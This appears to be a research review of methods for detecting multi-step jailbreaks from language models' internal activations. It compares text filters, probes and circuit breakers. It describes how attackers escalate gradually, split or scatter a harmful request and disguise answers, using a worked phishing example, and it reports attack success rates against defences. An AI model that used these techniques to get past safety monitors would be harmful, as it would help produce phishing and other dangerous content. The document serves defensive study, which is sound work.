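# Detecting multi-step jailbreaks from a language model's internal activations

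## What a multi-step jailbreak is and what an activation trace records

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to make a language model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. A multi-step jailbreak spreads its harmful aim over steps that each look harmless. The steps may all be in one long prompt or spread over several turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. A program that checks each message separately can miss such an attempt, so several research groups have tried to detect it by reading the numbers the model computes while it processes the conversation.

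Suppose a user asks a model how banks word notices to their customers, then what makes a message feel urgent, and then how an email displays a link. Finally, the user asks for a notice to one named customer. Each request is ordinary for someone who writes to customers for a living, but together the answers produce a phishing message, which imitates a trusted sender so that the recipient clicks a link or hands over personal details.

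*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, defines them as attacks in which the attacker advances a harmful aim across turns so that no single message exposes all of it. Recognizing the aim may require seeing the whole session or linking several sessions.

### How harmless steps add up

"Cascading" here means that each step introduces concepts that the model then combines by its own inference into a harmful result. In the example, the user's questions bring up the voice of a bank, then pressure, then a link, and the last request supplies a target, but the user never asks for a deception. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) breaks phishing down in much the same way. Its rule requires both that the model is creating content and that the content tells someone to click, grant access or give personal information, neither of which is alarming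 alone.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless case of this kind of joining in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The sentence did not mention Texas, but inside the model, patterns that stand for Dallas switched on patterns that stand for Texas, and these combined with the idea of a capital to produce the correct answer, "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas patterns and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the unstated concept to reach its answer. This example is one of the method's successes; it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Later work by Anthropic similarly found that once the concept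 "France" is active inside Claude, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested what happens when the joined result is harmful. They took 100 harmful requests from a standard collection and had a model cut each one into fragments, none of which stated the whole request. A neutral closing question then asked the model under test to put the information together. The hardest version used four fragments, f₁ to f₄, and left out a bridging concept z that the model had to infer for itself:

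(f₁ + f₂) → z, then (z + f₃ + f₄) → h

where h is the original request. In the phishing example, the unstated z would be something like "a message that pretends to come from the bank". With no filler text around the fragments, the 15 models gave a safe response to every request that appeared word for word. When they had to infer the request through z, the safe share fell to 52% on average, and it ranged from 93% for one model to 9% for another. The criterion for "safe" was lenient, since an automated judge counted a response as unsafe only if it gave the top score for carrying out the request. None of the leading models of autumn 2026 was in the test, so the percentages may not carry over to them.

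### Tokens, layers and turns

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds the update to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation, or hidden state, is a token's vector at one layer. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, it typically has between 3,000 and 8,000 entries, and usually no single entry stands for a concept a person could name.

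Within each layer, an attention component moves information between tokens, and a second component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately. In the usual design, attention lets a token receive information from earlier tokens but not later ones. If the model has the whole conversation in front of it, the activation at the last token of the fourth request therefore depends on the first three requests as well. Unlike a filter for single messages, a detector that reads only this activation can use information from the earlier requests, although that information may not remain easy to read there.

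Some detectors read other internal quantities. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting instructions hidden in outside content, includes attention weights and MLP inputs as well as the residual stream. The choice can matter considerably. Rozenfeld and colleagues found the concepts they were looking for 95.5% of the time in attention outputs, compared with 82.3% in MLP outputs.

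For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, a full record of the activations in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector would contain about 131 million numbers. An activation trace is an ordered selection from that record, or an ordered list of scores computed from it. A designer can take the trace along three axes.

The detector follows the text from left to right along the token axis. *TrajGuard* (2026) does this while the model writes its answer, reading a new hidden state for every token. Rozenfeld and colleagues also take a reading at each token, and they usually keep the results for the whole conversation, so a concept from an early answer still counts when another appears much later.

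Activations also form a sequence across layers, while the text stays fixed. The steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin occur in successive layers as the model computes a single next word. This kind of trace can exist within a single prompt, before the model has written anything.

The axis of turns has far fewer points. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, who want to stop AI agents from disclosing private information, store one activation for each turn, by default at the last token of the prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, write such a trace as

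h₀ → h₁ → … → hₙ₊₁

where h₀ is the state after the developer's standing instructions alone and each further state follows the arrival of new material. The new material can be a user's message. It can also be a search result or the output of a tool, since the study concerns agents, models that act through software. For the phishing conversation, a trace along this axis would hold the starting state and one state for each of the four requests.

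### From a vector to a score

A monitor needs to convert each activation, a vector of several thousand numbers, into a measurement it can use. The simplest way is to use a concept direction, a direction along which activations shift when a given concept is present. To find one, researchers collect activations from texts with the concept and from comparable texts without it, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The further a new activation lies along this direction, the more strongly it resembles the examples with the concept.

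A linear probe is a small classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each entry of the activation **a** by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = **w** · **a** + b

The probe raises a flag if the score reaches a chosen threshold. For example, with a three-entry activation (2, 1, −1), weights (1, 0.5, −1) and b = −2, the products add up to 3.5 and the score is 1.5, so a threshold of 1 produces a flag. Das and Fioretto train their probe with the constant b and then drop it when they filter prompts. This is harmless because it only changes the threshold needed.

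The weights **w** are also a direction, so a probe is similar to a difference of averages. The two methods can still give different directions, because the difference of averages doesn't account for how widely each group is spread, whereas training adjusts the weights to separate the two groups as cleanly as possible. Both methods reduce the concept to a single line, and Rozenfeld and colleagues point out that this may discard useful information.

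For a probe someone has to decide beforehand which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, which it picks from a very large stock, and many of these features turn out to match something that a person can name, such as a place or a tone of voice. The price is that training one takes a lot of computation, and nobody can be sure that the stock will include the concept a safety rule needs. (The tool that Lindsey and colleagues used on the Dallas sentence, a cross-layer transcoder, is related but does a different job: its features stand in for the MLP's own computation, so that one can follow how one feature leads to another.)

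### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts or conversations it flags. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 attacks and 20 of 1,000 harmless conversations. Its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold for flagging might raise the detection rate to 95% but also raise the false positive rate to 12%. Either rate means little without the other, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. The probability that a particular flag is correct also depends on how rare attacks are.

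A common way to choose the threshold is to start from a tolerable false positive rate. For a target of 10%, Wang and colleagues score a set of harmless conversations and set the threshold at the score that 90% of them stay below. The actual rate on new conversations can differ from the target, and on one of their two benchmarks it ranged from zero to 28%, depending on the model.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on whether one counts turns or conversations, because a detector that checks every turn has more chances to err in a longer conversation. If it flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless ten-turn conversations.

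### Where the steps lead

The hypothesis behind these detectors is that the trace may show where the steps lead before the text does. The model computes its activations from the text, so the trace contains nothing about the user that isn't in the conversation. If a fraudster and a bank's own copywriter type the same first three questions and receive the same replies, their traces are identical up to that point, and no probe can separate them. But the model may already have combined the bank, the urgency and the link into one representation that a simple probe can read, even though no single message states the aim and the model has not yet written the notice. Only a comparison can show whether a separate classifier that reads the whole conversation could combine them equally well.

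The hypothesis has more than one version. Das and Fioretto, like Wang and colleagues, expect an attack to move the activation in a particular direction, which they learn from examples of misuse. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, measures the total distance the activation travels, reasoning that an attacker moves it each time they build trust, change course or escalate. *PsychoPass* (2026) applies a similar idea to the path of the conversation, on the premise that a directed attack leaves a "geometric fingerprint" before any one turn looks dangerous. Distance and direction can give different results, because a harmless user who keeps changing the subject may move the activation a long way without moving it in any particular direction.

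There is reason to doubt that the model always joins the fragments in time. Lindsey and colleagues examined a jailbreak that hid a dangerous word in the initial letters of other words. The model assembled the word letter by letter as it wrote its answer and had no internal representation of the whole word before then, so a probe for that word on the prompt would have found nothing. The experiments of Fu and colleagues suggest that the model can also join the fragments without recognising the result as harmful. In one test with the reasoning effort turned down, the model's written reasoning showed this in 73% of cases. This evidence comes from text rather than activations, but if the activations show the same pattern, a probe for "harmful request" could fail to detect the jailbreak even when probes for the individual fragments respond.

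Traces also change for reasons unrelated to harm. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary tool use shifts the activation a little at each step, and that over a long task these shifts can add up and obscure the effect of an attack. *PsychoPass* warns that when successful attacks stop early and failed ones use all their turns, any measure that grows with conversation length will separate the two groups, even if it detects nothing about the attack. A fair test therefore needs conversations of equal length, including harmless ones that resemble the attacks in subject and in the tools they use.

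## Why text filters miss harm spread over several steps

A text filter checks the user's messages, the model's replies, or both, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Its designer chooses which of these it checks, how much text it checks at once, and what counts as harmful. Each choice can let some harmful content through, and attackers exploit this by spreading a request over several steps.

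### Four ways to spread a request

In gradual escalation, the user starts on a harmless subject and goes a little further with each message. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) collected examples in which the user takes between 6 and 34 turns to reach a harmful request. This can get past a simple filter, which compares each message with a fixed threshold and keeps no record of the result. Ten messages that each fall just short of the threshold will all pass.

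Even a reader with the whole conversation may struggle to tell where it turned toward harm. Kulkarni had a model write attack conversations and label each turn as benign, pivoting or adversarial, where a pivoting turn steers toward the harmful aim without yet asking for it. Three leading models then labelled a sample of 50 conversations without seeing the original labels. They identified 80–89% of the adversarial turns but only 65–86% of the pivoting ones. Kulkarni concludes that pivoting is ambiguous in the text and that activations can help detect it. But the same figures mean that a capable model can find most pivoting turns from the text alone.

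In controlled tests by Li and colleagues, an attack's success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organized the aim across turns than on a matching increase in length or number of queries. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that about half of an attacker's messages are enough, on average, to get equally far in a new conversation, so a detector can't rely on a long build-up.

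In a split request, the attacker divides a harmful question into several harmless ones, collects the answers and puts them together. In the phishing example, the attacker would ask separately about bank notices, urgency and links, then write the email without the model's help. Das and Fioretto call this a mosaic attack and point out that the attacker can plan all the questions in advance but needs an answer to every one. Unlike an escalating conversation, which usually reaches a message that a filter could recognise, a split request may never contain such a message, so it exploits filters that check each message separately. The defender has more time, because blocking any one question leaves the attacker with an incomplete answer. But if the attacker asks the questions in separate conversations, even a filter that checks whole conversations gets only one piece at a time.

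A scattered request places its pieces among other material in one long input and has the model reassemble them. The prompts of Fu and colleagues do this with fragments and a neutral closing question. A filter that checks one message at a time receives all the pieces, but many classifiers don't read to the end. The detector that Hu and colleagues built keeps only 256 tokens of each turn, so it misses any fragment further down in a long prompt. Other filters use a sliding window, meaning the last few turns or the last few hundred words, and *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack evades them if it extends beyond the window. Even a filter that reads everything may miss the request, because joining the fragments takes an inference that a filter trained only to recognise harmful wording will not make.

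The last structure disguises the answer. The attacker might agree on substitute words with the model early on, so that the answer looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question. This gets past an output filter that reads only the answer, and classifiers that read the question and answer together are a response to this problem. Das and Fioretto tested a simple version by telling the model to shift every letter of its reply by three places. A filter on the reply then finds only scrambled letters, but their activation probe, which works on the prompt, still recognised the attacks, though with slightly less confidence. This result doesn't show an advantage of activations over text, because the instruction scrambled only the reply and a text filter on the prompt would also have had the request in plain words.

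Attackers can combine these structures. Li and colleagues, who instead classify attacks by what the attacker controls, conclude that a safety mechanism confined to single turns is structurally insufficient. Their argument is about how much of the conversation the monitor receives, so it applies equally to monitors that read text and those that read activations.

### How existing filters performed

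Das and Fioretto tested Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. In their insurance scenario, an AI agent holds a patient's records and talks to someone from an insurance company. The agent may disclose only the patient's most recent hospital visit, current conditions, policy details and a few other things. The attackers try to extract more over 20 turns. Although the researchers had given Llama Guard the disclosure rules, it missed 65% of the attacks and flagged 100% of the harmless conversations.

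These percentages come from very few conversations. Das and Fioretto report 1,600 turns in all at 20 turns each, which makes 80 conversations, and they set aside half of them for testing. If half of those 40 were attacks, Llama Guard missed 13 of 20. But in the same comparison, a rival defence let through 2.5% of the attacks, which is impossible with 20 attacks because a single miss would be 5%. One missed attack makes 2.5% only if there were 40 attacks, in which case Llama Guard missed 26. A standard 95% confidence interval around Llama Guard's 65% miss rate runs from about 43% to 82% with 20 attacks and from about 50% to 78% with 40. Llama Guard clearly did badly, but its miss rate could easily have been ten points higher or lower.

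Reading too little at a time would explain why a filter misses attacks, but not why it flags every harmless conversation. Llama Guard flagged harmless conversations more often than attacks, so reversing its verdicts would have worked better. Its performance on single prompts, where nothing was spread over several turns, points to another cause. There it flagged all of the attacks, but also 76% of the harmless prompts. Apparently it reacted to requests for medical details whether or not the person asking was allowed to have them. Das and Fioretto attribute the failure partly to training on general notions of harm.

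Reading activations does not fix that problem. When Das and Fioretto trained a probe on general jailbreaks and tested it on single insurance prompts, its accuracy never exceeded 65% and was close to chance at many layers. The experiment also does not show how much seeing the whole conversation would have helped Llama Guard. The researchers write that they gave Llama Guard and the rival defence the rules, a description of the scenario "and/or" the earlier conversation, so it is unclear whether Llama Guard saw the earlier turns.

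The rival defence, a set of firewalls built from language models, also works on text. It stopped nearly every attack, but one part removed so much information from the patient's records that the agent could no longer complete any of the harmless tasks.

Kulkarni's comparison is much larger. It covers 1,797 conversations (963 attacks and 834 harmless) with 14,728 user turns. Kulkarni ran three existing products on them without further training: PromptGuard, a small classifier with 86 million parameters; LLM Guard, which uses the DeBERTa text encoder; and Lakera Guard, a commercial service.

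| Filter | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmless turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 19.8% | 16.1% | 3.5% |
| LLM Guard | 29.0% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.2% | 76.3% | 32.7% |

LLM Guard flagged harmless conversations about as often as attacks, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. PromptGuard did little better. Its false positive rate was 16.1% for conversations, though only 3.5% for single turns. Lakera Guard caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged about 636 of the 834 harmless conversations, so a company that used it in this form would have to review or refuse most of its ordinary conversations. It was somewhat sensitive to harm, flagging openly adversarial turns 2.3 times as often as harmless ones and pivoting turns 1.8 times as often.

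Two features of the data affect these figures. First, Kulkarni had a model write 200 deliberately difficult harmless conversations about subjects that also occur in the attacks, such as hacking and network security, which raises the false positive rates. Second, 166 of the attacks come from a public collection of real conversations, where Kulkarni counted a turn as adversarial if OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged it. Each of these 166 conversations therefore contains at least one message that a text filter had caught in isolation, which one would not expect of a multi-step jailbreak. The remaining attacks fit the description better, and most of them come from the same model-written set as the difficult harmless conversations.

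### Text detectors that follow the conversation

Researchers who work on text reply that the filters in these results may have failed because they read one message at a time, not because they read text. The most direct remedy is to give a large classifier the whole conversation again at every turn. This takes a lot of computation, because attention in a standard model compares every token with every other one. Hu and colleagues give the example of a conversation with 24 turns of 256 tokens each. Joined together, the turns have 6,144 tokens and require 6,144², or about 37.7 million, comparisons in each layer. Reading each turn separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. Several recent detectors therefore summarise each turn separately and then relate the summaries to one another.

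DeepContext, which Albrethsen and colleagues built at the security company Highflame, does this with a recurrent network, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. At each turn, a text encoder based on BERT, an older and fairly small language model, converts the user's message into a vector **e**. The network then updates its memory vector **m**:

**m**ₜ = (1 − **z**ₜ) ⊙ **m**ₜ₋₁ + **z**ₜ ⊙ **m̃**ₜ

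Here **m̃**ₜ is a proposed new memory, which the network computes from the current message and the old memory, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The gate **z**ₜ has entries between 0 and 1 that set how much of the proposal enters the memory. If one entry of the old memory is 0.2, the proposal is 0.8 and the gate is 0.25, the new entry is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A series of mildly suspicious messages can gradually raise an entry this way. A filter that applies a separate threshold to each message cannot detect this buildup. A classifier then computes the risk from the memory and the current message's vector. Including that vector keeps a single blatant message from being averaged away in a long, calm conversation.

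Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. It reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for both Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, two existing filters. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Detectors with very different error rates can have the same F1 score. With 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, a detector scores 0.84 if it catches about 152 attacks (72%) and raises no false alarms, or if it catches all 210 but flags 80 harmless conversations (10%). F1 also depends heavily on the test set. Kulkarni's figures for PromptGuard give an F1 of about 0.30, less than half of what Albrethsen and colleagues report for a filter from the same family, although the two versions may differ. Conversation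 length may also have helped DeepContext, since the attacks in its test have a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four.

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler use a hierarchical attention transformer, which has two levels. At the lower level, a pretrained text encoder converts each user or assistant turn into a summary vector and a vector for every token. At the upper level, a smaller network compares the summaries through attention, using their order and who wrote each turn, so it can detect when a user returns to a topic the model refused to discuss several turns earlier. It can also use the token vectors, in case the decisive evidence is a short phrase that a summary does not capture clearly. The researchers remove the assistant's final reply before running the detector, so its output depends only on the conversation up to the last user message.

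They trained this network on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 2.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best among the general-purpose models compared, catching 78.3% at a false positive rate of 5.8%. A text detector can do far better than the products in Kulkarni's table, though those were tested on different conversations.

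Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, caught 36.2% of the jailbreaks in this study when it read a window of the last four turns. Hu and colleagues also gave it the full conversation, had it judge the user's intent, the potential harm and any known jailbreak patterns separately, and took the majority verdict. This barely improved detection, to 37.0%, with almost the same false positive rate. When the researchers trained their own encoder and simply averaged its summaries of all the turns, it caught 75.6% at a false positive rate of 4.6%, even though an average contains no information about how one turn leads to the next. Much of the performance therefore seems to come from training on this kind of conversation, and attention between turns adds another 16.5 percentage points. Ordinary filters are limited partly because they read one message at a time, but a lack of suitable training may be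 just as important.

Training may also have given the network an advantage that it would not have in use. Models wrote about 55% of the jailbreaks and about 15% of the harmless conversations specifically for the study, and the training data include the same types of attack as the test data. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening or an ending with a training conversation, but this does not remove a shared style. The network could have learned to recognise that style, which Claude had no opportunity to do.

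The overall detection rate is even less informative about some of the structures described above. Only 94 of the 5,856 jailbreaks come from a collection of split requests, and 111 use word substitution to disguise their content, together making up 3.5% of the attacks. Since the detector missed 7.9% overall, it could have missed all of these and still reached 92.1%. Hu and colleagues do not give separate results for each type. Their study is good evidence that a text model can detect escalation and misleading framing, which make up most of the test, but weak evidence about split requests, where the case for activations is most interesting.

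*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the answering model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write an assessment of the conversation before each reply. The model first lists signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as claims of authority, gradual escalation and splitting a task into parts. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. From this it derives a risk score between 1 and 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3 and declines at 4 or 5. Considering both readings is meant to keep the model from refusing just because a subject is sensitive, or complying just because the latest message sounds innocent.

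The researchers trained the model on example assessments from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then refined its behaviour through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The reward penalises rating the risk one point too low twice as much as rating it one point too high. Across seven attack methods, two of which were kept out of the training data, attacks on the trained model succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model and 31.4% for the best competing defence. The trained model still complied with 93.3% of requests that sounded sensitive but were harmless, so the drop in successful attacks did not come simply from refusing more requests.

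These percentages are not detection rates, because an attack on TRACE can fail when the model recognises it but also when the model gives a poor or evasive answer, and some attacks failed even without a defence. The result still suggests that a fairly small model can learn to work out where a conversation is heading and act on it. It doesn't show whether the model's activations already held that information before the training, as a probe on an unmodified model would require.

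### What an activation detector has to beat

Das and Fioretto argue that text alone cannot reliably reveal multi-step jailbreaks, because an attack's meaning may be spread over several turns. This is a good reason to read several turns together, but text detectors can do that too, so it is not yet a reason to prefer activations. Kulkarni makes the stronger claim that text classifiers detect that a conversation touches on sensitive topics, while activations reveal that someone is steering the model. If that is right, an activation detector should outperform even a text detector that reads the whole conversation and is built to recognize steering.

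Researchers should therefore compare the activation detector with a text model that reads everything the monitored model reads, including its earlier replies. They should train both detectors on the same labelled conversations and compare them at the same false positive rate. The shared training data are essential. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a text detector trained on suitable conversations caught 75.6% of attacks, while one without that training caught 37.0%. If an activation probe trained on a particular kind of attack beats a commercial filter that wasn't, the training could account for the entire difference.

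Whatever their accuracy, activation detectors can add less delay than text filters because they use activations the model computes anyway. Das and Fioretto measured an extra delay of 0.06 milliseconds for their probe, against 379 milliseconds for Llama Guard. The advantage is smaller against specialised text detectors, since Albrethsen and colleagues report less than 20 milliseconds for DeepContext on a modest graphics processor. Text filters can be faster when a message is blocked. Llama Guard took 549 milliseconds in that case and the activation probe 632, because the probe has to wait for the much larger monitored model to process the message. Text detectors also work with models whose internals are inaccessible, such as those a company offers only as an online service.

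Of these studies, only Kulkarni's trains a text model and an activation probe on the same conversations. The text model uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. It caught 95.1% of the attacks but also flagged 58.6% of the harmless conversations. Adding a few other measurements of the text lowered these figures to 93.8% and 46.3%. The activation probes caught fewer attacks, between 85% and 89%, but flagged only 2% to 4% of the harmless conversations.

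This comparison uses equal data, but word counts are a weak baseline because they ignore word order and most of the meaning. They can indicate that a conversation is about breaking into computers, but not whether the user wants to prevent it or do it. Kulkarni wrote many of the harmless conversations on the same subjects as the attacks, which is a sensible way to test a detector but made word counts almost certain to fail. The result shows that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the probes' success, but it doesn't show how well a text model that follows the conversation would have done.

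Neither Albrethsen and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues compare their stronger text detectors with an activation probe, so their studies don't fill this gap. Hu and colleagues' benchmark includes 152 conversations from a collection called LAD, which is Kulkarni's abbreviation for *Latent Adversarial Detection*. The subjects of these conversations also match Kulkarni's, but Hu and colleagues don't report a separate score for them. A more informative test would train the hierarchical network on Kulkarni's 2,625 training conversations and run it on the same 1,797 test conversations as the probes. The network originally had 98,626 training examples, so it might do considerably worse with so few. In that case activations would have a practical advantage even if the text contains all the necessary information.

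## What a model represents as the steps add up

A detector that reads activations can only work if the model represents the harm in some form. When a user leads a model to a harmful answer step by step, the model may represent that answer as harmless as it writes it. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this from experiments at Microsoft. The experiments studied Crescendo, an escalating attack in which each message looks innocent and builds on the model's previous reply.

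### One answer with more and more context

The researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand against a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct that had extra protection against jailbreaks. The same conversations also worked on the ordinary version. One attack produced a phishing email, and the others produced harmful material about weapons, drugs and self-harm.

From each conversation they took the final, harmful answer and kept its wording fixed. They ran the model on that answer with only the last request in front of it, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. If p is a request, r a reply and n the number of turns, the input with the last k turns is

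pₙ₋ₖ₊₁, rₙ₋ₖ₊₁, …, pₙ, rₙ

In the phishing example with four requests, k = 1 gives the model only the request for the notice and the notice itself, while k = 4 adds the three earlier exchanges about the bank, the urgency and the link. The notice is word for word the same in both cases, so any change in its activations comes from the earlier turns.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe to classify these activations as harmful or harmless. The training data were 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, with each token of each reply as a separate example. The probe correctly classified 99.7% of held-out tokens for the ordinary model and 99.9% for the protected one. The researchers then applied it to the five answers. As k increased, the share of tokens classified as harmful tended to fall in both models, usually with a sharp drop when the second-to-last turn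 was included. The exception was a conversation about modifying a firearm, which the researchers suspect was unlike the harmful examples in the training data. When the whole conversation was included, the answers were closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones.

The probe's near-perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, so tokens from one reply could end up in both the training set and the test set. The two groups of exchanges also came from different sources, so the probe may have learned some difference between them other than harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell to what extent it captures the model's own representation of harmfulness. But these problems don't explain the trend, because the answer's style and content stay the same as k increases.

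### What in the conversation causes the shift

In three further tests, the researchers varied what came before the answer. When they replaced the conversation with a bare request for the harmful result, the share of tokens the probe classified as harmful rose clearly in every case. Whether the probe classifies the answer as harmless therefore depends on the conversation before it.

They also pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, removing the markers that show which parts the model wrote. The readings were almost identical, and four of the five attacks still worked, so marking the earlier replies as the model's own apparently made little difference. A multi-step jailbreak can therefore have much the same effect inside the model whether it arrives over several turns or all at once.

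In the remaining test, the researchers masked the model's earlier replies so that the final answer could not use them. This raised the harmful share for some conversations, such as the one about an illegal drug. It made little difference for others, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of the influence in those.

None of these tests separates the effect of an innocent-looking build-up from the effect of a long context. It would have helped to also test the bare request after an equally long, unrelated conversation. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a study of how to make refusals more constructive, includes a small version of this test. Its detector, which looks for a refusal-related signal at the last token of the prompt, responded to 93.0% of openly harmful requests on their own and 89.5% when a harmless question on the same topic and the model's reply came first. One harmless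 turn thus does little to hide an open request, but this result may not extend to ten turns or to a request that is never made openly.

All five conversations were attacks that had already succeeded against the protected model, whose protection was trained on the same collections of harmful and harmless exchanges as the probe. An answer that resembled the harmful collection would probably have triggered the protection, and the failed attack would not have been in the study. For the protected model, a low probe reading on the full conversation was therefore close to a requirement for inclusion. The same trend in the ordinary model is better evidence, but it still comes from five conversations, with no failed attacks or harmless conversations for comparison.

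Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo may work because no message contains anything openly harmful, so the activations stay in a "benign" region from turn to turn. The model would then keep complying until it has all the context it needs for the harmful answer. The researchers did not test whether pushing the activations out of that region would make the model start refusing.

Models' behavior gives some support to this idea. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed simulated conversations to a depth of 101 and found that the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by depth 11. The user's messages later became safer, but the replies did not recover to match, so the current message alone can't account for the decline. Earlier concessions remain in the context and may make further ones more likely, although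 the study does not claim that they are the only cause.

### Why circuit breakers transferred poorly

The extra protection in the Microsoft experiments was circuit breakers, a method that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Circuit breakers change the activations that occur while a model produces harmful text, so that it can't finish the answer even if an attacker gets past the refusals that ordinary safety training teaches.

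The training uses two collections of text. One contains short harmful requests and answers that an uncensored model wrote. The other, the retain set, contains things the model should go on doing as before, including ordinary chat conversations and refusals. Let **h** be an activation in the original model and **h′** the activation for the same text in the model under training. On harmful text, training reduces

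max(0, cos(**h**, **h′**))

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On the retain set, training reduces the distance |**h** − **h′**|, which keeps those activations where they were. After training, a harmful answer should send the activations in a direction that the rest of the model can't use, and the text often breaks down into nonsense.

Against single-turn attacks, this reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B carried out from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over ten test conditions. Zou and colleagues argued that the method should work against any attack, because the representation that produces a harmful output does not depend on how the attacker elicited it. The Microsoft experiments contradict this assumption, since the same harmful answer had different activations depending on the conversation before it. If a long build-up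 makes the answer resemble ordinary chat, the training on harmful examples may not affect it, and the training on the retain set may even have helped preserve it. Zou and colleagues did limit their conclusions to single-turn conversations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the consequence with automated Crescendo attacks. An attacking model pursued ten harmful aims, with up to ten turns and ten chances to back up and try again, and another model judged the results. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers reduced successes by about a sixth, compared with nine tenths in the single-turn tests.

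The effect varied widely between aims. For a manual on making an incendiary weapon, success fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, but for a phishing email it fell only from 83.3% to 75.0%. For the firearm modification it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%, which could easily be chance. The researchers planned 20 attacks per aim and model, but most of the percentages aren't possible with 20 attempts, so some attempts must be missing from the count. The judging model sometimes disagreed with the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out the five attacks for the detailed study by hand.

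Zou and colleagues also tried using activations only for detection. A probe scored each token of the reply as the model generated it and stopped the reply if any score exceeded a threshold. On single-turn attacks against Llama 3 8B, this lowered the average success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers lowered it to 3.1%. Each defence led to refusals on 6.2% of ordinary requests. The attackers in these tests did not know about the probe.

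Bullwinkel and colleagues used a probe of the same size and trained it on the same collections, so their results are a reason for caution about this kind of detector. But they don't report how often the probe detects Crescendo attacks. A detector that needs only one flagged token can still stop an answer in which most tokens look harmless.

### When the model has the parts but not the whole

In the Crescendo conversations, the complete harmful answer was in the model's context, and the probe still classified most of it as harmless. The hidden-word jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku fails to trigger a refusal for a different reason. The prompt hides the name of a weapon and asks how to make one, but the model has no representation of the whole word until it has written it. The patterns for the separate letters combine only in the probabilities for the next token,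 and in about one case in ten the model gets the end of the word wrong.

After the model wrote the word, two features related to harmful requests became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of the strength they reach when a user asks openly. The name of the weapon was in the model's answer and the instruction to explain how to make something was in the user's message, but the model had not yet connected them into a harmful request. It did so once its answer restated the request in full. Features for making the weapon then rose to roughly 80% of their level for an open request, and the model stopped at the start of the next sentence, after revealing some information.

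To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues artificially switched on a feature for making the weapon as soon as the word appeared, and the model could then refuse at once. Switching on features for the weapon in general never raised the probability of an immediate refusal above 6%. This is stronger evidence than Bullwinkel and colleagues have for their explanation, because it shows that the missing combination affects what the model does. But the evidence comes from a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that other jailbreaks may work differently.

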